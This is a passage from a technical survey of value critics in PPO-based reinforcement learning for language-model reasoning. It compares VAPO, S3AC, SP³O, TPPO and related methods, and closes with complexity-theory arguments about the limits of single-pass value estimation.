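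The second repair is to train the critic with λ = 1 and keep a lower λ for the policy, which reduces noise in the policy's updates. The two values can differ because the critic's λ sets its training targets, while the policy's λ sets how the advantages use the critic's estimates. According to Yuan and colleagues, noise also does less harm to the critic, since fitting an average to noisy targets is less sensitive to noise than following a policy gradient.

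They tested VC-PPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

Both runs used a policy λ of 0.95, so the two repairs together account for the rise from 5.6% to 41.3%. The paper's evidence for each repair alone is weaker. It reports 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate values of λ, the same score as with λ = 1 for both policy and critic, so that test seems to measure the benefit of lowering the policy's λ rather than the harm of training the critic at 0.95.

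With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. VC-PPO had no such advantage outside mathematics. It scored 48.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 49.4% for GRPO, and the two scored almost the same on Codeforces programming problems.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the answer

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and replaced the policy's fixed λ. The weights 1, λ, λ², … in GAE add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly how many upcoming tokens count toward an advantage. At λ = 0.95 this is 20 tokens, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO makes it a fixed fraction α of the answer's length H, which gives the rule that Wei and colleagues later used:

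1/(1 − λ) = αH, so λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

With VAPO's setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The policy still depends heavily on the critic, because the final reward has a weight of only about 0.005% for a token halfway through a long answer.

VAPO also made four changes unrelated to the critic's accuracy. It raised the upper clipping limit, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and gave every token equal weight in the update, so that long answers counted for more. It added some direct imitation of correct answers, and it sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts in place of one answer to each of 8,192. On Qwen2.5-32B, Yue and colleagues removed each of the seven changes in turn:

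| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The three changes to the critic or λ are among the four with the largest effects, and the run without critic pretraining collapsed much as plain PPO did. The effects are not independent, because the drops from removing each of the seven changes add up to 123 points, while the whole recipe gained only 55 over PPO.

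DeepSeek had reported an AIME score of 47% using GRPO on the same base model, and DAPO, a refined critic-free method, had reached 50%. VAPO peaked at 60% to 61% in each of three runs, which is better evidence of reliability than most papers on critics provide. These scores are from 2025 and newer models do far better, so only the comparison between methods still matters.

### Plain PPO with λ = 1

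A simpler way to avoid both errors is to set λ = 1 for both policy and critic, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* when they trained Qwen2.5 base models with standard PPO. The final reward then keeps its full weight, and an inaccurate critic adds only noise, which they expected large amounts of data to average out.

The recipe worked on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek used on the same base model, the largest scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 47.0%. In a separate test with λ = 0.95, rewards rose much more slowly and answer length collapsed.

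This seems to contradict VC-PPO, where λ = 1 was the worst setting for the policy. The likely explanation is that VC-PPO always used a pretrained critic with λ = 1 targets and varied only the policy's λ. The formulas in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* use one λ for both the policy and the critic, so lowering it probably also made the critic's targets worse. If so, bootstrapping helps only once the critic is accurate enough to rely on.

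Hu and colleagues also checked whether their critic assigned credit well. It gave low values to text stuck in a loop, such as the same fraction repeated dozens of times. In most training iterations, the tokens in these loops received more negative advantages than GRPO would have given them. The low values cannot explain this stronger penalty, because at λ = 1 the advantage is R − V(s), so a lower value makes the advantage of the tokens that follow less negative. One possible cause is that GRPO gives no penalty when every answer in a group fails.

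The VAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* teams disagree about whose recipe is better. Yue and colleagues, who developed VAPO, point out that *Open-Reasoner-Zero* only matched critic-free methods. Hu and colleagues reply that VAPO had reached only about 60% of *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s score after the same number of iterations. VAPO's final score was about 12 points higher than *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s.

### Starting with an untrained critic

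*Li²SAO* later measured how bad a critic can be at the start of training. It used a version of SAO, the method of one attempt per prompt, without the large-scale critic pretraining that Hou and colleagues call essential. The critic started as a copy of the policy, Qwen3-4B, with a new output layer, and trained for ten steps before policy updates began. At that point, its explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a programming tool. It reached zero at about step 30 on mathematics and step 36 with the tool.

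On mathematics, this version trailed GRPO by 9.9 points after 100 steps and 11.1 after 200, but only 1.7 after 500. With the tool, it was 6.0 points behind after 100 steps and 1.4 ahead after 500. *Li²SAO* attributes the early deficit to the untrained critic. This explanation fits the tool task, where the gap was present from the start, but it fits mathematics less well, because accuracy on the training problems fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

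*Li²SAO* removed the early deficit without a separate pretraining stage by starting with a group baseline. The policy trains on group comparisons while the critic learns which answers in each group succeed. Training switches to the critic once it passes set accuracy thresholds.

*EVPO* (2026) tests two similar remedies on the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake. One replaces the critic with the batch's average reward as the baseline for the first 25 or 50 steps. The other trains the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy starts to learn. Both improved on standard PPO. *T1* (2026), which presents an agent that works in a computer terminal, likewise trained a full-size critic on its whole task set before one of its main runs, and used λ = 1 throughout.

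### Pretraining on better data at larger scale

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, argue that pretraining a critic only on the starting policy's answers gives it little evidence that long reasoning can succeed, although the policy will soon produce much more of it. For their 35-billion-parameter starting model, only 5.0% of answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates.

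S3AC therefore pretrains the critic on answers from policies of different strengths, including later and better ones. This critic was more accurate early in training than one pretrained on less varied answers, but the other critic caught up as it learned from new answers. The final benchmark averages were 80.78 with S3AC's critic and 79.86 with the other. The variety of the data may not explain this small gain, because S3AC's critic also had nearly ten times as many tokens to learn from.

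The other two changes concern the critic's new output layer, which uses weights w to turn the network's internal state h into an estimate, w · h. If the estimate is off by e, the gradient for w is e · h, and the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is e · w. Because w starts small, the output layer's gradient is much larger than the rest of the network's. The layer had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient length in the first ten updates. Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a set limit, so the output layer's large gradient also causes the rest of the network's already small gradient to shrink further.

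S3AC initializes the critic's output weights with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 so that the first estimates are close to zero. Compared with a standard deviation of 0.01, this cut the early error from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final error from 0.24 to 0.21. S3AC also raises the gradient clipping limit from 1 to 10. Clipping then affected 12.5% of updates instead of 99.7%, but the final error was 0.20 with either limit. This may be because many optimizers already rescale gradients.

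The rest of S3AC's recipe combines earlier ideas. The critic trains with λ = 1 and a learning rate five times the policy's, and it makes two passes over each batch while the policy makes one. As in SAO, the critic's attention layers stay fixed during pretraining, and the policy uses VAPO's formula with α = 1.5 instead of 0.05. For a token halfway through an answer, this change in α raises the weight of the final reward from about 0.005% to 72%, so S3AC relies on its critic far less than VAPO does.

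The critic has a second use in S3AC, which is to choose prompts. Before the policy writes anything, the critic's estimate for the bare prompt gives a predicted success rate p. S3AC combines it with the record of S successes in N past attempts:

p̂ = (S + 3p) / (N + 3)

In most runs, it then accepts the prompt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the predicted success rate. This probability is highest when p̂ is 0.5. A new prompt with a predicted success rate of 95% has a 43% chance of acceptance. This reduces the number of samples spent on prompts where all answers would succeed or all would fail.

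The table compares S3AC with the best critic-free method in each setting. Scores are averages over three to seven benchmarks, which differ between models.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Best critic-free method | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
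| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Part of S3AC's lead at 35 billion parameters comes from prompt selection. With groups of eight and prompts sampled uniformly, it scored 79.0, so about 1.5 points of its 4.1-point lead over the GRPO variant depend on selection. At 397 billion parameters, S3AC led on all five benchmarks without prompt selection.

With one answer per prompt, S3AC trained stably at 35 billion parameters for 1,600 policy updates, while both critic-free methods improved at first and then declined. One of these, FlashREINFORCE, uses the batch's average reward as its baseline. Its developers' paper, *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), reports that it trained stably for 6,000 updates, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model. Training with one answer per prompt therefore does not always need a critic. The paper acknowledges that a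 learned critic can assign credit more precisely in tasks with many turns.

S3AC takes 27% to 40% more wall time per policy update than the GRPO variant. The comparisons give each method a similar number of updates, not equal time, so the GRPO variant could have made more updates in the time S3AC used. Shen, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs or test agent tasks.

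### Are scalar critics too unreliable to train?

*DeepSeekMath* gave the difficulty of training a critic as one reason for GRPO. S3AC's run at 397 billion parameters and the use of SAO for the even larger GLM-5.2 make it hard to maintain the stronger claim that scalar critics cannot be trained reliably on long reasoning in large models. Scale may even help, since in S3AC's pretraining the 397-billion-parameter critic had a lower and steadier error than the 35-billion-parameter one, although it also had more data.

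However, training can be stable without accurate credit within an answer. With α = 1.5, much of a critic's role is to act as a baseline, which mainly requires estimating how hard the prompt is. S3AC's critic does this well. Its estimates for bare prompts tracked actual success rates, and long failed answers received advantages near zero on hard prompts and strongly negative ones on easy prompts. The only evidence that its estimates track progress within an answer is two examples in which the estimate rose as the model approached a result.

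The explained variance of the 35-billion-parameter critic also suggests that prompt difficulty accounts for much of its accuracy. Near the end of training, explained variance was 0.67 with one answer per prompt and 0.37 with a group of answers per prompt. The group runs discarded prompts whose answers all succeeded or all failed, which left less variation in difficulty for the critic to predict.

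The recipes may not transfer to new settings either. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different kind of scalar critic, compared VAPO with plain PPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B-Base, VAPO averaged 32.0% and PPO 34.6%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the two were nearly level, at 37.6% and 37.5%. GRPO beat both methods on both models.

This test differed from the one VAPO passed in 2025. The PPO baseline already used λ = 1, so its reward signal did not fade. Wang and colleagues list VAPO's higher clipping limit, adjusted λ and imitation of correct answers, but do not mention critic pretraining, the change that mattered most in VAPO's own tests. If they left out critic pretraining, their version lowered the policy's λ before the critic was accurate enough to bootstrap from.

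## Why scalar critics miss changes in value within an answer

A critic can judge a prompt's difficulty well and still be of little use for finding the step where an answer went wrong. In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on MATH problems and compared the critic's estimates for unfinished answers with Monte Carlo reference values. Few estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference early in training, and the share never rose above about 65%. Averaging the results of nine fresh continuations gave an estimate that close 70% to 90% of the time. The critic often gave high values to unfinished answers that the policy almost never completed correctly, and low values to ones that it nearly always did.

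Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the critic could at least rank alternatives. They sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest Monte Carlo value. For most of training, the critic was about as accurate as random guessing (20%), and it improved only slightly later. Sampling nine continuations per step identified the best one with high accuracy, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect.

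Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, did not reveal this problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score in this range even if it misses every change in value within an answer. For example, suppose that differences between prompts contribute 0.16 to the variance of the true values, and changes within answers contribute 0.04. A critic that gives each answer's average value at every position then has an explained variance of 1 − 0.04/0.20 = 0.8, although its scores do not distinguish a good next step from a bad one.

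The critic's error also grew as an answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Estimates made by sampling, in contrast, became more accurate later in the answer, because the outcome was more nearly settled.

Better values did improve the policy. VinePPO, which replaces the critic with sampled values, matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates with the 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, though each update took longer. However, the two methods differ in more than the accuracy of their values. The PPO runs used λ = 1, while VinePPO takes the difference between successive sampled values, which removes much of the noise from the final reward.

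### Flat estimates where the true value jumps

In 2026, Li and colleagues studied how a critic's estimates change within an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems and measured the value at 19 evenly spaced points in each of 64 answers by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The measured values often jumped from one point to the next, but the critic's estimates barely moved, and some of the changes went in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. As training went on, the critic's average estimate for an answer became better at separating successful answers from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer.

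In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had described a similar pattern, which they call the tail effect. In ten randomly chosen problems, the critic's estimates for right and wrong answers overlapped until close to the end of the answer, then moved apart. The policy has usually made its mistake long before that point.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the flattening outside language. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid with holes, its moves are partly random, and the true chance of reaching the goal is known for every cell. When they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's value estimates became smoother across the grid and less accurate. However, the critic probably also received less training per cell on the larger grid, which may partly explain the result.

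### How one outcome per answer flattens the estimates

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, the target at every position is the final reward R. Let v₁, …, v_T be the critic's estimates at the T positions of one answer, and let v̄ be their average. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over positions gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(v̄ − R) times the average of vₜ − v̄. That average is zero by the definition of v̄, so

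(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term on the right depends only on the average estimate. The second is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so any change in them adds to the loss.

Suppose an answer starts well, contains a serious error halfway, and fails. The critic correctly estimates 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 at four positions. With R = 0, the loss is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.41, of which 0.25 is the square of the average estimate and 0.16 is the variance of the estimates. On this one answer, a critic that estimated 0.5 throughout would have a lower loss, 0.25, even though it missed the drop in value.

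The true value still minimizes the expected squared error at every prefix. For a prefix s, the expected squared error of an estimate v changes with v at the rate 2(v − E[R | s]), which is zero exactly when v is the true value. In the example, the failed answer pulls the first two estimates down from 0.9, but nine in ten answers that begin this way succeed and pull them back up. At those positions, an estimate of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible critic, flattening the estimates would not lower the loss.

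In real training, a long prefix usually occurs only once, so the critic has to infer the nine balancing successes from similar answers.

The overlap between neighbouring prefixes makes this harder. Two successive prefixes differ by one token, and Li and colleagues found that the critic's internal states for them are nearly the same. Their gradients are also nearly parallel, though less so for prefixes further apart. A failed answer of 4,000 tokens provides 4,000 training targets but only one outcome, so thousands of similar updates push the estimates toward the same number. To show a sudden drop in value, the critic must learn to give very different outputs for almost identical inputs.

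### Training the critic at three positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, Sparse PPO (SP³O), trains the critic only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus a fourth at 95% in answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still estimates value at every token, and the policy's training is unchanged. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks and six benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning.

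| Model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The critic's estimates also improved. Li and colleagues subtracted each answer's average from both the estimates and the Monte Carlo values, so that only changes within the answer counted. SP³O's squared error was then 36% lower than PPO's at the 30% mark, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. SP³O trains its critic at these positions, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The only evidence for other positions is a set of plots for six prompts.

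It is less clear why the method works. With three random positions, the smaller model's accuracy was 36.59%, slightly below ordinary PPO, so sparsity alone does not explain the gain. Random positions in a long answer are usually far apart, so this result also counts against the idea that avoiding similar updates at neighbouring positions is enough. The variance term also remains in the loss, since the same split applies to the three estimates SP³O trains, and the method leaves only the estimates in between out of the loss.

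The fixed schedule itself seems to matter. Training at 20%, 50% and 80% of the answer gave 44.65% accuracy, close to the standard version. Training at 16 or 64 positions gave rewards close to those of ordinary PPO, although results varied noticeably between runs. Training the critic near the end of answers may be part of the reason. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy fell to 44.10% and repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%. Answers stuck in a loop tend to be long, so a critic not trained near the end of long answers may not learn that such answers fail.

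### Getting the direction of change wrong

A critic that underestimates every change in value could still be useful if it got the direction right. *TPPO*, by Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SPPO, tested whether the critic did so on Qwen3-8B-Base. At each of five checkpoints during PPO training, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts. They made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic's estimates moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

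The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so it did no better than chance. In one answer to a trigonometry problem, the policy wrongly stated that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success dropped by 0.992 across this step, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Such an error changes how credit is shared within an answer. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V(sₜ), so the difference between neighbouring advantages is

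Âₜ − Âₜ₊₁ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the estimate rises across a harmful token, that token receives more credit than the one after it, when it should receive less.

### Building each estimate from the last

A standard critic estimates the value of each prefix separately. Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) instead computes each estimate from the previous one, using a relation between successive true values that follows from Bayes' rule.

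Suppose the policy writes action a after prefix s, and the reward is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule gives the chances of success and failure after the action:

P(R = 1 | s, a) = V(s) · P(a | s, R = 1) / P(a | s)

P(R = 0 | s, a) = (1 − V(s)) · P(a | s, R = 0) / P(a | s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(a | s). The left side becomes the odds of success after the action, and V(s)/(1 − V(s)) is the odds before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

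log-odds after = log-odds before + log [ P(a | s, R = 1) / P(a | s, R = 0) ]

An action therefore raises the value if it is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones, and lowers the value if it is less common.

In the third step of the algebra answer, the model discards a valid solution and the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1. If 600 of 1,000 continuations from the prefix before that step succeed and 400 fail, the odds of success are 600/400 = 1.5. If the faulty step appears in 30 of the successes (5%) and 270 of the failures (67.5%), it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.675, or about 0.074. The new odds are 0.111, which is a value of 0.1. Counting directly gives the same value, because 30 of the 300 continuations with the faulty step succeed. In natural logarithms, the change in odds is 0.41 − 2.60 = −2.20 (rounded).

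TPPO's critic outputs a number f at each position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

V(sₜ) = σ( f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first number sets the starting log-odds, and each later number is a change in the log-odds. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log V(sₜ) for a successful answer and −log(1 − V(sₜ)) for a failed one, averaged over positions. This loss requires no labels for individual steps and no additional samples.

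In practice, TPPO differs from a standard critic mainly in how it represents lasting changes in value. After a fatal error, a standard critic has to produce a low estimate separately at every later position, whereas in TPPO one large negative number at the error lowers all later estimates. The training signal also differs, because each TPPO number affects every later estimate and its gradient sums the errors from that position to the end. However, the Bayes relation holds only for the true values, and the learned numbers need not match the true log ratios.

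To test the design by itself, Wang and colleagues trained several critics on the same fixed policy. A standard critic with cross-entropy loss predicted the direction of change correctly 50.70% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.29% to 52.13%). TPPO's critic did only a little better, at 52.71% (51.67% to 53.77%), and the two intervals overlap slightly.

The policy improved much more. These are average scores in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per prompt in training:

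| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points on the smaller model and 8.4 on the larger. With one answer per prompt, it beat PPO by 7.5 points on the larger model. TPPO also helped a 9-billion-parameter model on programming tasks. Its largest lead over PPO was 15.5 points on LiveCodeBench, partly because PPO had lowered the model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%.

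### Why a small gain in direction came with a large gain in accuracy

Even when Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, TPPO's critic reached just 53.94% in the fixed-policy direction test, against 51.14% for the standard critic with the same loss. Without that filter, the score could hide an important improvement, because the test counts a change of one success in 128 continuations as heavily as a drop from near-certain success to near-certain failure. A critic that caught only the few large drops would improve training a great deal while barely raising its score.

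Other measurements suggest that TPPO's critic rarely lowers its estimate suddenly. Wang and colleagues report that the amounts it adds to its log-odds at each token had a standard deviation of about 0.002. To fall from 0.6 to 0.1 within a 50-token sentence, the estimate would need an average change of about −0.05 per token, roughly 25 times that standard deviation. The starting log-odds also hardly varied, so the first estimate was about 0.49 for nearly every prompt. If these figures are typical of the main runs, the critic's estimates drift toward the right level over hundreds of tokens and seldom jump at the decisive step.

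A better level could be enough to help. At λ = 1, the critic's errors only add noise to the gradient. If the true value is V and the estimate is V̂, the average squared advantage is

V(1 − V) + (V̂ − V)²

Suppose an early error has cut the chance of success to 0.02. A flat critic that still estimates 0.5 gives the tokens after the error an average squared advantage of 0.25, while an accurate critic gives them 0.02. Hundreds of tokens that no longer affect the outcome therefore add about thirteen times as much noise with the flat critic as with the accurate one. TPPO's estimates on AIME answers were closer to the Monte Carlo values than PPO's at every position tested, which fits this explanation. TPPO also had smaller policy gradients, and its outputs stayed more varied.

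The critic's lead also grew during training. Over the last four checkpoints, TPPO's critic led PPO's by 3.9 to 6.8 points in predicting direction, though each critic was judging answers from its own policy. A small early improvement may have led to a better policy and better data for the critic. TPPO kept its lead when the team lowered the policy's λ to 0.95 or 0, which makes the update depend directly on changes in the estimates.

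Over the same four checkpoints, the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's did, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. At λ = 1, any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a successful answer a positive advantage and a failed answer a negative one. The test counts such an estimate as wrong only when all the continuations end the same way as the original answer, which makes the reference advantage exactly zero.

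PPO's policy seems to have produced such settled prefixes more often. At the four checkpoints, the share of intervals with any measured change in value was 14, 15, 20 and 19 points higher for TPPO than for PPO. The gains in sign agreement were almost the same, at 15, 17, 20 and 19 points. Most of the reported gain therefore probably comes from differences between the two policies' answers rather than from better credit assignment.

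The loss function accounts for part of the improvement in accuracy. Switching a standard critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved PPO, but not to TPPO's level. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early and did worse than plain PPO, so the running sum helped only when combined with cross-entropy.

The choice of baseline also matters. Li and colleagues' plain PPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.5% on the same seven benchmarks, 11 points above the PPO run in *TPPO* and above the TPPO run. The untrained model scored almost the same in both papers, so the gap comes mainly from training. The two teams, which share several members, trained on different problems. TPPO might add less to a stronger PPO run, just as SP³O gained 8.0 points on the smaller model but only 2.0 on the larger one, where PPO was already stronger.

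### Classification losses and one value per prompt

In *Start Classifying*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the critic's loss but not how its estimates relate to one another. Their method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, spread over two or three bins. PPO then uses the average of the bins, weighted by the predicted probabilities, as a single value.

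On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 15.88% to 18.74%. A control with only two outcomes, success and failure, scored 15.50%, so treating the problem as classification does not explain the gain. Making the bell curve a third wider reduced accuracy to 17.00%, and replacing it with a single bin reduced it to 14.86%.

The paper treats squared error as statistically valid and attributes the gain to easier optimization and better calibration. Measured against 256 continuations, the standard critic's estimates were too high for prefixes likely to fail and too low for those likely to succeed. HL-Gauss reduced this error. The paper did not test whether the new critic follows changes in value within an answer more closely.

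In *SPPO*, Wang and colleagues stopped trying to track changes in value within an answer. Their critic reads only the prompt and estimates the policy's chance of success. Every token in the answer then receives the same advantage, which is the reward minus this estimate. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but SPPO needs only one answer per prompt. On five mathematics benchmarks, SPPO averaged 48.06% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 44.06% for PPO and 47.08% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SPPO averaged 58.11%, against 56.44% for PPO and 57.44% for GRPO.

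Adding cross-entropy loss to ordinary PPO did not help in these experiments, and the team stopped the run after 500 steps because its scores were falling. *TPPO* reports that the same change improved PPO, but with different starting models and training problems, so the benefit may depend on the setting.

*TPPO* also includes SPPO, whose critic ignores the answer, among its baselines. With eight answers per prompt, SPPO scored 35.6% on the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.0% on the 8-billion-parameter one, both within about a point of PPO. SPPO's critic was thus about as useful as PPO's, which reads every token of the answer.

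A larger critic may not solve the problem. SPPO scored slightly higher, at 58.56%, with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic than with a 7-billion-parameter one, though estimating a prompt's difficulty may not require a large model. Shan and colleagues found similar errors on unfinished answers in scalar critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they attribute partly to the limits of a single forward pass.

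## Whether a single forward pass can compute the value

Better training made scalar critics more accurate, but they still computed each value in a single forward pass over the prefix. Shan and colleagues argue that one pass is often not enough, however large the critic. The policy makes one pass for every token it writes, perhaps thousands before the answer is complete, and each pass can build on the tokens before it. A scalar critic has to predict the outcome of those passes in just one.

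Their argument combines four claims from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require:

1. In some decision tasks, the value is as hard to compute as any problem in a class called P.
2. One forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.
3. TC⁰ is smaller than P.
4. A transformer that writes out enough reasoning can solve every problem in P.

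If all four are true, there are tasks whose values a generative critic could compute and a scalar critic could not.

### The classes TC⁰ and P

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The steps may depend on one another, so step 5,000 might not be able to start until step 4,999 is finished.

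TC⁰ is a class of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. These circuits are built from four kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, for example at least half. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited processors. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and whose depth stays below a fixed limit for inputs of any length.

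Taking the majority of a million bits is in TC⁰, because a single threshold gate can do it. The circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its description and input values, is probably not in TC⁰. If each of 10,000 gates can take its inputs from any two earlier gates, the longest path may run through thousands of them. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, and most researchers doubt that a general shortcut exists.

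The circuit value problem is also P-complete, which means that a simple procedure can translate any problem in P into it. If a fixed-depth computation could solve it, fixed-depth computations could solve every problem in P. Complexity theorists widely believe this is impossible, and Shan and colleagues assume that it is.

### A task that is easy to do and hard to predict

The link to reinforcement learning comes from Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, who turned the circuit value problem into a decision task. Here is a circuit small enough to work through by hand:

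| Gate | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Constant 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Gate 1 AND gate 2 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT gate 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 1 AND gate 4 | 1 |

At the start, the agent sees the rules, but the value column is blank. Each action picks a gate, and the environment fills in that gate's value if the values of its inputs are already known. The agent earns a reward of 1 at each step where the last gate has the value 1.

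An ideal policy fills in the gates in order, which takes almost no computation. But the value at the start depends on the last gate's output. The ideal policy earns a total reward of at least 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and nothing if it outputs 0. Telling these two values apart therefore solves the circuit value problem.

Feng and Zhong prove that fixed-depth circuits can compute this task's rules and its best policy, even without threshold gates, while computing the optimal value is P-complete. They extend the construction to every P-complete problem. They also describe tasks whose optimal values are NP-complete to compute, which is probably harder still. Those tasks matter less for critics because their best policies are equally hard to compute, so we would not expect a practical language model to follow them.

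The same pattern appeared when they fitted small networks to data from four simulated robot tasks. At every network size, the error was largest for the value, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the environment's rules and rewards. These networks were not transformers, and the experiment cannot distinguish limits on what a network can represent from failures of training to find a good fit.

### Why written reasoning adds power

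A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that fixed-depth threshold circuits can simulate the whole network if the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is close to practice, since the base-2 logarithm of 8,192 tokens is 13 and real networks typically use 16 or 32 bits. The result is plausible because much of a transformer's work is computing weighted sums over many tokens, and threshold circuits can add many numbers in fixed depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends this limit on what transformers can compute to precision far beyond practical use.

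Feng and Zhong combine this limit with their own result to show that, if TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the values in the circuit task for inputs of every length. Such a transformer can still represent the task's optimal policy.

The limit does not apply to a model that reads its own output, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, because each pass can use results the model has already written. In the circuit task, the model could write down the value of one gate at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on problems that are hard to solve in parallel, including the circuit value problem,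 with the largest gains in models with few layers.

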